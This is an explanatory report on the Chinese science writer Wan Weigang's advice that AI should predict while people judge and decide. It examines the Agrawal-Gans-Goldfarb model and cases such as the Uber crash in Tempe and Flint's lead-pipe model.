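# Wan Weigang on what people should do in the AI era

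## Wan Weigang's writing on AI and the economists he draws on

Wan Weigang (万维钢) is a Chinese science writer. In Elite Daily Lesson (精英日课), his subscription column on the learning app Dedao, he has explained AI to general readers since 2020 and advised them on how to work, study and make choices alongside it. His central advice is that AI should predict, while people judge, decide and bear the consequences. He credits this division of labour to Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, three economists at the University of Toronto who modelled it mathematically five years before ChatGPT appeared.

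### From a column on GPT-3 to *The Turning Point*

Wan has a background in physics and speaks of research as something he used to do. On 30 July 2020 he published his first column on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The column was about GPT-3, made by the American company OpenAI. GPT-3 could already write a short program from a description, draft an article and answer questions, but OpenAI had not opened it to ordinary users. Wan later admitted that, without trying it, he had not appreciated how powerful it was.

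He also began with the usual doubts. In a column on AI-drawn pictures, written before ChatGPT, he held that such systems understood very little of the real world, and he quoted the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argues that language carries only a small part of human knowledge. By the time he returned to the question in *The Turning Point* (拐点, 2024), Wan was much less confident of this. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had impressed him with the argument that a model trained only on text still works out that purple is closer to blue than to red, though it has never seen a colour. This change of mind affects all of Wan's later advice, because he tells people to rely on judgment even though he thinks machines are already cleverer than people at a great deal. He described GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, as a weak form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning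 AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work.

In 2023 he followed the new AI models in a series in the column's fifth season. He moved his family to the San Francisco Bay Area and interviewed developers and founders there. *The Turning Point*, from the Taihai Publishing House, grew out of that series and keeps some of its format, with readers' questions and Wan's answers after the chapters. The preface is titled "People should be fiercer than AI" (人要比AI凶), a slogan about keeping control of one's tools. Wan knew that books on AI date quickly, but he hoped this one would last longer because it dealt more with principles, economics, education and philosophy than with particular products.

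Much of the book retells and applies other people's frameworks. Wan draws on Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher for the claim that AI is an event on the scale of the Enlightenment, and on the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram for the limits of neural networks. His discussion of business, organisations and the split between human and machine work comes mainly from *Power and Prediction* (2022), the second of the economists' two books on AI. He names it as his source, though the central idea is older than that book.

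### Cheap prediction and the value of judgment

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb set out their argument for general readers in *Prediction Machines* (2018), which treats AI as a fall in the price of prediction. When a product gets cheaper, people use more of it and want more of whatever goes with it. Forte Labs, in a summary of both books, gives the example of artificial light, which has become about 400 times cheaper since the early 1800s and now lights empty streets all night. The economists' favourite example is the spreadsheet. It spared bookkeepers hours of recalculation and made accountants and analysts more productive, because somebody still had to choose which calculations were worth running.

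The argument depends on keeping three words apart:

- Prediction means using available information to estimate how likely each possible outcome is.
- Judgment means deciding how good or bad each outcome would be, and so which risks are acceptable.
- A decision is the choice of an action, and it combines a prediction with a judgment.

Software can estimate that a card payment has a 2 per cent chance of being fraudulent, but the bank can't decide whether to approve it without also knowing how much it would lose by paying a thief and how much by embarrassing an honest customer at the till. *The Value of Judgment*, the eighth chapter of *Prediction Machines*, makes the same point about carrying an umbrella. The chance of rain is of little use to someone who does not know how much they dislike getting wet. The chapter concludes that better prediction makes such judgment more valuable, and that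 only humans can supply it.

The formula is also used outside economics. *Prediction Machines*, a US Air Force Academy ECE course page, pairs it with the commander's duty to exercise judgment and make decisions about risk.

### The model behind the claim

The formal version is more cautious than the book. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a draft they marked "very preliminary", Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017) start from the textbook account of choice under uncertainty. In that account, a person chooses the action *x* with the highest expected payoff *u*(*x*, θ), where θ is the unknown state of the world. Prediction makes the person's beliefs about θ more precise. The economists drop the textbook assumption that the person already knows *u*, or what every result would be worth. In their model, people find out what they want by thinking about it, which takes time.

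The model has two states, with probabilities μ and 1 − μ, and two actions. The safe action pays *S* in both states. The risky action pays either *R*, which is better than *S*, or *r*, which is worse, and the person does not know in advance which it will pay in each state. Before any thinking, the person puts the chance of the good payoff at *v*₁ in state 1 and *v*₂ in state 2. Prediction reveals the state, and judgment reveals the risky action's payoff in whichever state the person chooses to think about.

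An example with numbers made up for this report shows how the two interact. A family can stay at home, which is worth 6 to them, or go to the coast, which is worth 10 if they enjoy it and 0 if they don't. The weather is equally likely to be hot or cool, and they learn which from a forecast. They use judgment to work out whether they would like the coast in that weather. Assume for now that this takes no time or effort.

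Suppose they have no idea which weather they would enjoy it in, so that *v*₁ and *v*₂ are both one half. A trip is then worth 5 on average, and they stay at home. A perfect forecast changes nothing, because even if they know it will be hot, they have only an even chance of enjoying the trip. If they think through what they would enjoy but have no forecast, they go only if they would enjoy the coast in both kinds of weather. The chance of that is one in four, which raises their average payoff to 7. With both forecast and judgment, they go whenever the coming weather suits them, and the average is 8.

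Suppose instead that they are certain they love the coast in the heat (*v*₁ = 1) and think there is a one in ten chance that they would like it in the cool (*v*₂ = 0.1). This time the forecast alone is nearly enough to make the decision.

| What the family has | No idea when they would enjoy the coast | Sure about heat, doubtful about cool weather |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 6 |
| Forecast only | 6 | 8 |
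| Judgment only | 7 | 6.4 |
| Forecast and judgment | 8 | 8.2 |

For the undecided family, the forecast is worth nothing without judgment and 1 with it. Economists call such goods complements because having one makes the other more valuable. For the family that is almost sure what it wants, the forecast is worth 2 without judgment and only 1.8 with it, so the forecast and judgment are substitutes. In the draft's general result, prediction and judgment are complements when *v*₁ and *v*₂ are close together, and always when they are equal, but become substitutes when *v*₁ and *v*₂ are far apart.

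Prediction and judgment are also more useful together when judgment takes time. Suppose each period of thinking succeeds half the time and each period of delay reduces the payoff by a tenth. Without a forecast, judgment now adds only 0.14 for the undecided family, because the family may spend its effort on weather that never arrives. With a forecast, it thinks only about the weather that is coming, and judgment adds 1.27. The forecast is worth 1.14 to this family, slightly more than the 1 it was worth when judgment took no time. Agrawal and colleagues find more generally that prediction tends to help most where judgment is neither very easy nor very hard.

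They then relax the assumption that the forecast is perfect. A designer may have to choose between an AI that answers often and one that answers rarely but reliably. The better the user's judgment, the more the designer should lean towards reliability.

The argument has two limits as career advice. *Prediction Machines* presents the rising value of judgment as a general rule, but in the model it holds only when people have not already worked out what they would do in each case. If the bank knew for certain which payments were fraudulent, it would refuse those and approve the rest, without having to weigh the risk of paying a thief against the risk of embarrassing a customer. Better prediction can therefore make some judgment unnecessary. The model also covers only a single decision-maker's payoffs and does not include wages, so it cannot be used to estimate how many people could earn a living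 by exercising judgment.

The economists also assume, rather than derive, that only humans can work out payoffs. Their reason was that in 2017 no AI could infer what a person values beyond simple experiments in closed settings. The assumption was reasonable at the time, but it depended on the technology of the day. A machine that could learn a person's preferences well enough from what they say and do would take over part of the judging that the model reserves for people, and the algebra would still be valid.

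### *Power and Prediction*: why decisions move

*Power and Prediction* examines why so many firms had tried AI but so few were making money from it. The economists answer by comparing AI with electricity, and Wan retells the comparison at length. Edison had his light bulb in 1879, yet twenty years later only 3 per cent of American homes had electric power, and even in 1910 builders of new factories still tended to choose steam. Swapping one power source for another (a "point solution") saved a little money. Giving each machine its own motor (an "application solution") saved more, but required redesigning the machines. The large gains came when owners no longer had to crowd everything around a central steam shaft and could redesign the whole factory, which made the assembly line possible. The economists call this a "system solution" and thought AI had barely reached it.

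AI's equivalent of moving the machines is moving the decisions. When one person had to both predict and judge, it made sense to give the choice to whoever could predict best. Once a machine predicts, that reason disappears, and the decision right, the recognised authority to make a given choice, can pass to someone else. Taxi drivers once spent years learning a city's streets, but navigation software lets anyone who can drive do the job. Farmers used to check the forecast and choose their own sowing day. Then weather companies began telling them the best days for a particular crop, and in 2013 the seed company Monsanto bought one of those companies, so that the firm selling the seed could also direct when to sow it, moving the decision away from the farmer whose harvest was at stake.

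Better prediction also replaces rules with decisions. People leave for the airport hours early because they cannot foresee the traffic or the queues. With a good enough forecast, they could decide when to leave for each trip.

None of this happens smoothly. Wan repeats an example from the economists, in which two other economists built a system to predict heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. Using a few indicators, it made more accurate predictions than the doctors did. It showed that doctors were sending some patients for invasive tests they did not need and sending home others who needed them. Most hospitals were still unwilling to adopt such a system. In Wan's account, they would have had to retrain staff and review procedures, and the change would have upset the balance of power between departments.

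Adopting AI can also cause problems outside the organisation. A restaurant that always ordered 50 kilograms of avocados a week starts using AI to predict demand, and orders 15 kilograms one week and 150 another. The restaurant wastes less, but its supplier now has to cope with varying orders, as does every earlier supplier back to the farm. Wan concludes that AI works best when a whole supply chain adopts it together, and that until then it may make the economy less stable.

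### Does the framework cover chatbots?

Wan remarks that the economists had in mind systems that predict in the ordinary sense, for drug discovery, product recommendation or the weather, rather than generative language models such as ChatGPT, which he is writing about.

Stretching the meaning of "prediction" can close the gap. In their 2017 draft, Agrawal and colleagues define it as using known information to generate new information, and a passage on cheap prediction in Outlook Business counts language translation among the new prediction problems. Forte Labs goes further, saying that when ChatGPT is asked for the capital of Delaware, it predicts what the user wants to hear. Wan explains a language model as a device that keeps choosing a likely next word.

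But the family on its way to the coast needed the chance of each outcome, not a likely next word, so that they could decide for themselves how much they would like each one. A chatbot asked whether to accept a job in another city will usually return a recommendation that already mixes guesses about what will happen with assumptions about what matters. The user has to separate the two before applying the economists' division to the answer.

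## Who should decide: AI's predictions, human judgment and responsibility

In *The Turning Point*, Wan uses the economists' definitions to argue that people should have the final say. A decision, he writes, is a prediction plus a judgment. AI predicts better than people do, so people should leave prediction to it. But an AI doesn't get wet, lose money or go to prison when a choice turns out badly. Only people suffer the consequences and can answer for them, so people must judge and keep the power to decide. He compares this to hiring a chief executive who is more capable than the owner in every way. The owner still can't hand over all the decisions, because the owner's money is at risk.

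This argument conflates two reasons for human control. One is that only the person who will live with an outcome knows how much it matters to them. The other is that somebody has to take the blame. These reasons often support giving the decision to different people, as in both of Wan's main real-life cases.

### One forecast, two choices

Wan borrows his simplest example from the physicist Tim Palmer's book *The Primacy of Doubt*. The host of an outdoor party can rent a tent, and the forecast gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. The usual rule is to rent the tent if it costs less than the probability of rain multiplied by the loss rain would cause.

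Suppose the tent costs 600 yuan and would keep everyone dry. One host is holding a party with a house nearby and puts the harm from rain at 1,000 yuan. With a 30 per cent chance of rain, the expected loss is 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 yuan, so the tent isn't worth renting. Another host is holding a wedding and puts the harm at 5,000 yuan, which makes the expected loss 1,500 yuan and the tent well worth renting. Dividing the cost of the tent by the harm gives the chance of rain above which each host should rent it, which is 60 per cent for the party and 12 per cent for the wedding. If the forecast rose to 50 per cent, neither host would have a reason to change plans.

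Wan treats the result as advice, because the host has to judge how large the loss would be. He says an AI can't know how much it matters that a guest gets rained on, whether the guest is the Queen of England or the host's mother-in-law. He adds that people learn some of these values only by experience. For example, everyone has heard that a red-hot iron hurts, but people don't know how much until one burns them.

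The rule also assumes that the host cares only about averages. It treats a one in ten chance of losing 10,000 yuan as equal to a certain loss of 1,000, but many people would pay extra to avoid the gamble, and how much extra is also a matter of judgment.

### Setting a line or a price

People can't deliberate over every braking decision a car makes, so Wan suggests that they set a threshold in advance and let the machine apply it. A self-driving car might have to brake whenever the chance that the object ahead is a person exceeds 0.01 per cent, or 0.00001 per cent. The threshold has to be above zero, or the car would never get anywhere. Payment networks already work this way, with a committee deciding in advance what chance of fraud is too high. For risks to the public, Wan relays the suggestion in *Power and Prediction* that a body like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves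 new medicines, should set the threshold.

An engineer who sets the threshold in the tent rule is also putting a value on a life, perhaps without noticing. If braking would always save the person, a threshold of 0.01 per cent implies that a death is about 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop. Lowering the threshold to 0.00001 per cent raises that ratio to about 10 million.

Wan's other method is to turn the risk into a price. A driver with a rented car can take a direct road or a scenic one, which has more pedestrians and so more accidents. Most people wouldn't know what to do with the two accident rates. If insurance for the scenic road costs 1 yuan more, the driver only has to decide whether the view is worth 1 yuan. The choice shows a preference that the driver may be unable to describe, which economists call a revealed preference.

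The price is convenient for the driver, who can compare it with the view, but the pedestrians who might be injured have no say in it. If the insurer pays 500,000 yuan for an injury, a fair premium of 1 yuan means one extra injury in every 500,000 trips. The method respects the judgment of everyone affected only if the compensation makes up for the harm, which is impossible when someone dies.

### Who should hold the decision right

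Wan offers a moral test and an economic test for who should decide. Under the moral test, it is whoever bears the consequences. Under the economic test, it is whoever's choice makes the whole organisation most efficient. He thinks the two need not conflict, since a larger gain is easier to share.

Once front-line staff no longer make the best predictions, Wan would consider moving decisions to the people whose interests are closest to the firm's, the people most affected, or those who best understand the possible consequences. Those who used to make the predictions would then have to explain them instead of making them. A meteorologist could tell officials what a 5 per cent chance of a tornado means for their town. Radiologists might explain diagnoses to patients, though Wan concedes that their profession may not survive.

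The moral test doesn't fit ordinary professional work well. When a doctor makes a mistake, the patient suffers, yet Wan wants to hold the doctor responsible. If only those who bear a result could decide it, judges couldn't sentence defendants, because judges don't serve the sentences. Wan has a different objection to AI in the courts. He is convinced that AI judges would make society fairer than it is now and that most people would accept their rulings. But he worries that a person who lost a case would want to know why, and the only explanation available might be that the AI had estimated a rather high risk of reoffending. That is an argument for requiring judges to give reasons, and it also applies to human judges who give none.

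The comparison with the business owner is also weaker than it looks. Owners let executives make most decisions, and later in the book Wan praises boards that stay out of daily business. Owners keep the power to set the terms and to dismiss the executive. Bearing the consequences gives people a strong claim to choose and remove whoever decides for them, but not to make each decision themselves.

Wan insists that a machine must not decide for itself what counts as harm. This is one of his objections to the novelist Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, under which a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey people unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself where the other laws allow. The laws leave the robot to decide whether a violent film harms its audience, or whether locking up a criminal to save others counts as harm. Wan thinks it absurd that an armed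 drone should answer such questions before firing. He also holds, following Wolfram, that no written rules could fully control an AI. A threshold set by people avoids part of the problem, because people have chosen the acceptable risk, but the machine still has to work out what is in front of it.

### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In Wan's account, the software detected an unknown object six seconds before the impact, but the estimated probability that it was a person was below the threshold for braking. By the time the estimate rose, it was too late to brake. Wan concludes that the prediction was imperfect but usable, and that the fatal mistake was in judgment.

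The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and described a different failure. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", then settled for a while on "bicycle". It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane, when she was walking into the car's path. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, this was mainly a failure of prediction, and a stricter threshold would have made little difference because the software kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's way.

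The failure of judgment came afterwards, in the rules Uber had built into the software. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision altogether, not merely to make it less severe. At the deceleration that Tempe police calculated for that car and road, a Volvo doing 43 miles an hour needs about 21 metres to stop. The car covered about 22 metres in those last 1.2 seconds, so full braking at once would at least have made the impact far slower. Uber had weighed needless braking against missed hazards, as Wan says people must, and had chosen badly. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking.

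Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars, and it seldom checked the recordings it had of the remaining one.

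Only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, faced criminal charges. In a 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable as a company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. According to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, questions whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. It also reports that Uber quickly reached a settlement with Herzberg's family.

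So the courts held a human being to account, as Wan says they must. But Vasquez had not chosen the one-second delay or decided that one operator was enough. Keeping a person at the controls gave prosecutors somebody to charge, but other people had made the judgment that Wan considers decisive. The settlement also shows that an organisation can answer for harm by paying, which Wan's emphasis on flesh and blood leaves out.

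### Flint's lead pipes

Wan's example of a shift in who decides comes from Flint, Michigan, where thousands of homes had lead water pipes and the city's records didn't reliably show which. Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues built a statistical model to recommend homes for inspection and pipe replacement, and updated it as new results came in (*ActiveRemediation*, 2018). In Wan's account, the model was 80 per cent accurate, but residents complained that the city was replacing their neighbours' pipes and not theirs. The mayor then dropped the model, accuracy fell to 15 per cent, and a court ordered the city to follow the AI again.

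The numbers are roughly right, but they are hit rates, the share of excavations that found a pipe in need of replacement, rather than measures of the model's accuracy. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019) reports 6,228 such pipes from 8,833 homes inspected through 2017, or about 70 per cent, with a rate above 80 per cent in the last months of that year. In 2018, crews explored 10,531 properties and found 1,567, about 15 per cent. Eric Schwartz, one of the model's developers, told Michigan Public (2019) that the drop took only a few months.

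The predictions held up well. The model predicted the highest concentration of lead in the Fifth Ward, where crews dug 163 times between January and August 2018 and found lead 156 times. In the Second Ward, where it predicted little, they investigated 1,220 homes and found lead at 46. Route Fifty gives several reasons why the city dug in the wrong places. A new contractor set the predictions aside, and its project manager left five of Schwartz's emails unanswered. The administration didn't want to explain to any councillor why their district had no work. The mayor, Karen Weaver, recalled residents complaining, "You did my neighbor's house and you didn't do mine." There were also fewer lead pipes remaining than early estimates had suggested.

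Part of this came from judging the same forecast differently. The engineers considered a hole that exposed copper a waste, while the mayor, whose residents had been poisoned by their own water supply, saw it as proof that one more family was safe. She wanted a guarantee that no computer model could give. CBS News later reported that prioritising homes with known lead lines had kept crews from working through neighbourhoods systematically, and that the city eventually had to check every pipe anyway. Even so, the order of digging mattered, because families in the Fifth Ward went on living with lead pipes while crews uncovered copper elsewhere.

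Wan overstates the court's part. The city was already bound by the settlement of a lawsuit brought by a group of local pastors, represented by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental organisation. According to NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*, in 2019 the two sides themselves agreed to go back to the model and asked the court to approve the deal, which it did that March. The court's order made the city finish about 4,000 high-priority addresses before digging anywhere else.

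The records support Wan's larger point. Before the model existed, residents could complain about the order of the work but had little way to show it was wrong. Once the model had produced a probability for every address, the NRDC's lawyers could argue that the city was digging in the wrong places, and the state of Michigan could threaten to withhold payment. The model's predictions let outsiders challenge a decision that officials had controlled. But Wan's two tests don't settle who should have made that decision. The people bearing the consequences included both families with lead pipes and families who only feared they had them, and the two groups wanted different things.

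### Can a machine learn the judgment?

The economists leave judgment to humans because they assume machines can't work out what people want. But in their 2017 draft, Agrawal and colleagues also study a person who remembers each judgment and eventually doesn't have to think through the same question again. In principle, people could write down for a machine any judgment they can remember and reuse.

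Wan's scenic road example shows how a machine could learn a person's judgment without being told. Suppose a driver takes the pretty route when it costs 1, 3 or 5 yuan extra and refuses at 8. A navigation app can then infer that the view is worth between 5 and 8 yuan to this driver, and it can choose the route without asking whenever the difference falls outside that range. The price was supposed to leave the judgment with the driver, but each choice also gives the app data for predicting the next one.

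When a reader asked how AI handles unpredictable questions, Wan gave the example of someone asking GPT what moving to Shanghai would be like. He replied that GPT can at best predict what would probably happen to someone similar. For 50 such people, it would give the average or most likely life among them, and some of the 50 would end up far from it. Someone who has never lived in Shanghai has also made no past choices there for a machine to learn from. Wan's answer works well for rare decisions that change the person making them, but much less well for buying groceries or driving home, where a machine has plenty of past choices to learn from.

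A perfect forecast of what someone would choose does not give anyone permission to choose for them. A husband may know exactly what his wife would order and still be wrong to order it without asking. If machines become good at predicting preferences, Wan will have to base his case for human judgment on consent and accountability, because he will no longer be able to argue that machines don't know what people want.

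### Approving and handing over

People who keep the right to decide may not use it well. Vasquez had full authority to take the wheel. After the crash, Uber responded by putting a second operator back in the car and monitoring in real time whether operators were paying attention.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared mainly in tasks that required a choice between options, and in cases where the AI alone outperformed the people. These results support Wan's warning that people shouldn't meddle with predictions that a machine makes better. However, the experiments came out between 2020 and mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about the strength of current models.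 Most also had the person and the AI work on the same question, whereas Wan would leave prediction to AI and judgment to people, so the results don't show whether people judge well when judging is all they have to do.

Wan doubts that people will want to make decisions themselves. In his chapter on productivity, he asks why anyone would consult an AI's forecast and then decide about the umbrella, when the AI could arrange both the umbrella and the trip to the airport. He writes that when that time comes, you will gladly hand it the decision. Yet elsewhere in the book he calls giving tasks directly to AI weak and dangerous. Answering a reader, he says that AI only advises and that people remain free to ignore it, though their insurers may charge them more for doing so. People who couldn't afford the higher premium would have less of that freedom.

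Some AI agents can now make purchases on a user's behalf. The user still pays for whatever the agent buys, so under Wan's moral test the right to decide stays with the user, who may lend it to the agent and take it back. A spending limit would be the kind of threshold he recommends. But a limit of 500 yuan controls only how much the agent can spend, so it wouldn't prevent the agent from buying the wrong birthday present for 80 yuan.

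## Using AI as a tool, and the role of taste

Much of Wan's practical advice is about guiding AI and checking its work. For example, a shopper who wants an AI agent to buy the right present has to tell it something about the person and then look at what it finds. Wan's slogan, "people should be fiercer than AI", adapts the actor Ekin Cheng's line in a car-racing film that people have to be fiercer than the car. He means that users should stay in control and treat AI as an assistant, which can help them reach judgments faster and take over chores they would rather not do.

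### Letters, houses and reports

Wan's example of giving up control is a personal letter. Someone who worries about sounding impolite asks ChatGPT to write it, and ChatGPT does it well, even in verse. But the recipient may know that ChatGPT wrote the letter, or may have ChatGPT summarise it instead of reading it. Wan asks what ChatGPT has then added, and whether AI shouldn't make people value frankness more. The argument works for letters that matter because the sender took trouble over them, but not for a complaint to a landlord, or for someone writing in a foreign language who can't be frank without help.

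Wan sees three ways for people who stay in control to use AI. The first is to get information fast. When answers arrive in seconds, people ask more questions and follow a subject further than they otherwise would. He warns that the answers are often wrong and that users should check anything important against the original document. In 2023 he paid for ChatPDF, a program that answers questions about a document, and gave it a 150-page paper. It got many details wrong, misread the logic in several places and made some things up. He concluded that he would have to read the paper himself.

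The second use of AI is finding out what one wants. Wan borrows an example from the podcaster Hao Peiqiang, in which a house-hunter asks AI for cheap homes. The results are too far from the office, so the buyer asks again within a smaller area, and the next list makes them think about floor space and schools. People in the economists' model work out what they want by thinking, but the house-hunter does it by reacting to results, so the AI influences the buyer's judgment as well as informing it. For example, a buyer who sees only new flats may never learn that they would have loved an old one.

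The third is forming one's own view. Wan thinks a report is pointless if it contains nothing of the author's own, though an author who relies only on their own thinking doesn't need AI. In his view, AI should supply information, ideas and advice, while the author chooses the direction and takes responsibility for the conclusions.

He turns this into a routine in which a user first searches widely through a mass of material for insights, then narrows down, decides what they think and takes control of the result. Since public information is now easy to get, Wan no longer sees much point in building a personal archive of it. He would rather people saved their own new ideas and interpretations.

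He also tells readers to always assume that everyone else has ChatGPT. An experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), supports this rule. About 300 people wrote very short stories, some with story ideas from an AI. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

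### Prompt, generate, select

Wan uses a picture he made in Midjourney, a program that turns descriptions into images, to explain how people create things with AI. He asked for a UFO flying over ancient Egypt with people looking up, and he added a few settings. Midjourney returned four pictures in the style of Egyptian wall paintings. He didn't think they were good enough, so he pressed a button for another set, asked for variations on one he liked, and had the program refine the variation he preferred. The finished picture shows a huge craft with lit windows hovering near a pyramid while a crowd in the desert looks up.

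Wan calls the pattern "prompt, generate, select". He painted nothing, but he counts writing the request and choosing among the results as creative acts because they drew on his knowledge and taste. Taste here means the ability to tell which of several competent results is worth keeping. He admits that a professional science-fiction artist would have done better.

Selecting an option is judgment in the economists' sense, and here Wan's advice mostly repeats theirs. Generating options goes beyond their model, in which the possible actions are known from the start, like the family's choice between staying at home and going to the coast. The family can learn the weather at the coast from a forecast, but a chatbot can suggest a lake they have never heard of. Agrawal and colleagues' broad definition of prediction arguably covers the suggestion, but their model still has no way to value an extra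 option.

Generation and taste are complements, as forecast and judgment were for the undecided family. Suppose Midjourney makes four pictures, each equally likely to deserve any score from 0 to 10. Someone who picks at random averages 5. Someone with perfect taste averages 8, because the best of *n* such pictures averages 10*n*/(*n* + 1). With only one picture, both would average 5, so taste would add nothing.

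But Wan also says it is hard to make Midjourney draw badly, because it learned from the work of professionals. If every picture scores between 8 and 10, a random pick averages 9 and a pick made with perfect taste averages 9.6, so taste now adds 0.6 points instead of 3. An illustrator competing for a commission may care a lot about that difference, but someone making a birthday invitation probably won't. As AI's worst results improve, good taste matters less for everyday work.

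Wan advises people who aren't experts to leave their requests to AI partly vague, as a homeowner might name a style and let the decorator work out the rest. He supports this with an argument about law from the writer Liu Han. China's Company Law lets a firm that is small or has few shareholders go without a supervisory board, but it doesn't define "small". A firm with 5 million yuan of registered capital might be small in a rich region and large in a poor one, so a fixed number would make the law unworkable.

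Officials and courts can decide later what "small" means, but Midjourney turns a vague request into pictures immediately, often in the most obvious way. When Wan asked for pictures of ancient Egypt without specifying a style, the first four all looked like ancient Egyptian art. People who make the same vague request are also likely to get similar results, which is a problem if everyone else has ChatGPT too. Vagueness is most useful to people who don't yet know what they want and are willing to reject the first results.

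### Owners, voters and users

Wan thinks people have always worked this way. Owners tell employees what they want, leave them to do it and judge the result. He finds the comparison reassuring, since hardly any bosses have lost their place to a subordinate. Voters treat governments similarly, and Wan cites the political scientist Christopher Wlezien, who compares public opinion to a thermostat. Most people don't know how an air conditioner works, or even what the ideal temperature is, but they know when they are too hot. In the American figures Wan uses, support for the government follows consumer confidence with a delay of three to six months.

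The thermostat analogy depends on people being able to judge the result. Anyone can see whether they like a picture, but a tenant who asks a chatbot to draft a lease may not notice that it lacks a repairs clause until the roof leaks. Wan's account of politics suggests part of the remedy. He says that most voters ignore policy details and that politicians listen to the perhaps 1 per cent who follow them. The tenant likewise needs someone who understands leases. AI users do have one advantage over voters, because they can compare four pictures side by side, while voters can't see how the same four years would have gone under a different government.

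His reassurance about bosses applies mainly to owners. An owner with poor taste still keeps the firm because it is legally theirs. An employee who now only writes requests and picks results has no such protection, because the employer could do both directly.

### Micro-decisions

In a later book, *People Are Fiercer than AI* (人比AI凶), Wan extends the idea of selection to daily life. According to a reader's review, *Read Wanweigang's "Humans Are More Dangerous than AI"*, the book's central idea is the "micro-decision", such as what to concentrate on today, what tone to take in a reply or whether an opportunity is worth the effort. The reviewer reports Wan's view that work used to reward people for doing things right and now rewards them for deciding what the right thing is. In this account, these choices also gradually shape the person who makes them, so people have a reason to keep making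 them even when AI would choose just as well. The economists' model leaves this out because it values a choice only by its payoff.

The reviewer also says that Wan quotes the philosopher Jacques Derrida, who thought a decision made without any struggle is only a routine operation. By that standard, a car that brakes at a preset threshold isn't making a decision. But Wan recommends such thresholds, so his readers need a way to tell which small decisions to keep for themselves.

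Some heavy users of AI already have too many tasks. Kuaidao Qingyi (快刀青衣, 2026), in *AI越强，我们为什么反而越忙？* ("Why does stronger AI make us busier?"), describes a research trip to Silicon Valley with a "Teacher Wan", very probably Wan Weigang. Almost everyone they met said they now worked longer hours. Yang Guangyu, an AI scientist, once pushed three desks together to hold nine screens of AI agents, which kept stopping to wait for his instructions. He found this more addictive than video games, because people are ashamed of skipping meals to play but proud of skipping them to work. Kuaidao Qingyi recommends crossing out 99 tasks in every 100 and keeping the one that only you can judge or that truly interests you.

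### Does relying on AI weaken thinking?

For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues divided 54 people from universities around Boston into three equal groups. One group wrote short essays with ChatGPT, another with a search engine and the third with no tools. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity over three sessions. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked.

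After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups, who used a search engine or no tools. Nine ChatGPT users felt the essay was fully their own, and three felt it wasn't theirs at all. Of those who wrote without tools, 16 claimed full ownership. None of the search-engine users disowned their essay completely, but only six claimed full ownership, so the loss of ownership isn't unique to AI.

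These results support Wan's warning about handing over a whole task. They don't show lasting harm, since weaker connectivity during a task may mean only that the task took less effort. In a fourth session, 18 participants swapped conditions and returned to topics they had already written about. Those who switched from writing unaided to using ChatGPT remembered more of their work than those who switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided. That would favour thinking first and consulting AI afterwards, but each of these groups had only nine people.

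In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work. The workers said they had thought critically on about 60 per cent of these occasions. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability. They also said their effort had shifted from gathering information to checking it, and from doing tasks to overseeing them.

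Wan recommends roughly the same change. The survey suggests that this change is easier for people who could have done the task themselves, which makes his advice riskier for beginners. But the survey relies on people's reports of their own thinking and can't establish cause. Workers may trust AI most on easy tasks that need little thought anyway.

### Does taste stay human?

Wan believes AI can produce new ideas. He heard of an experiment in which experts found AI-drafted grant proposals more novel than scientists' proposals, and he says that if he still did research, he would give ChatGPT recent papers and ask it for topics. Someone would then have to choose among the topics.

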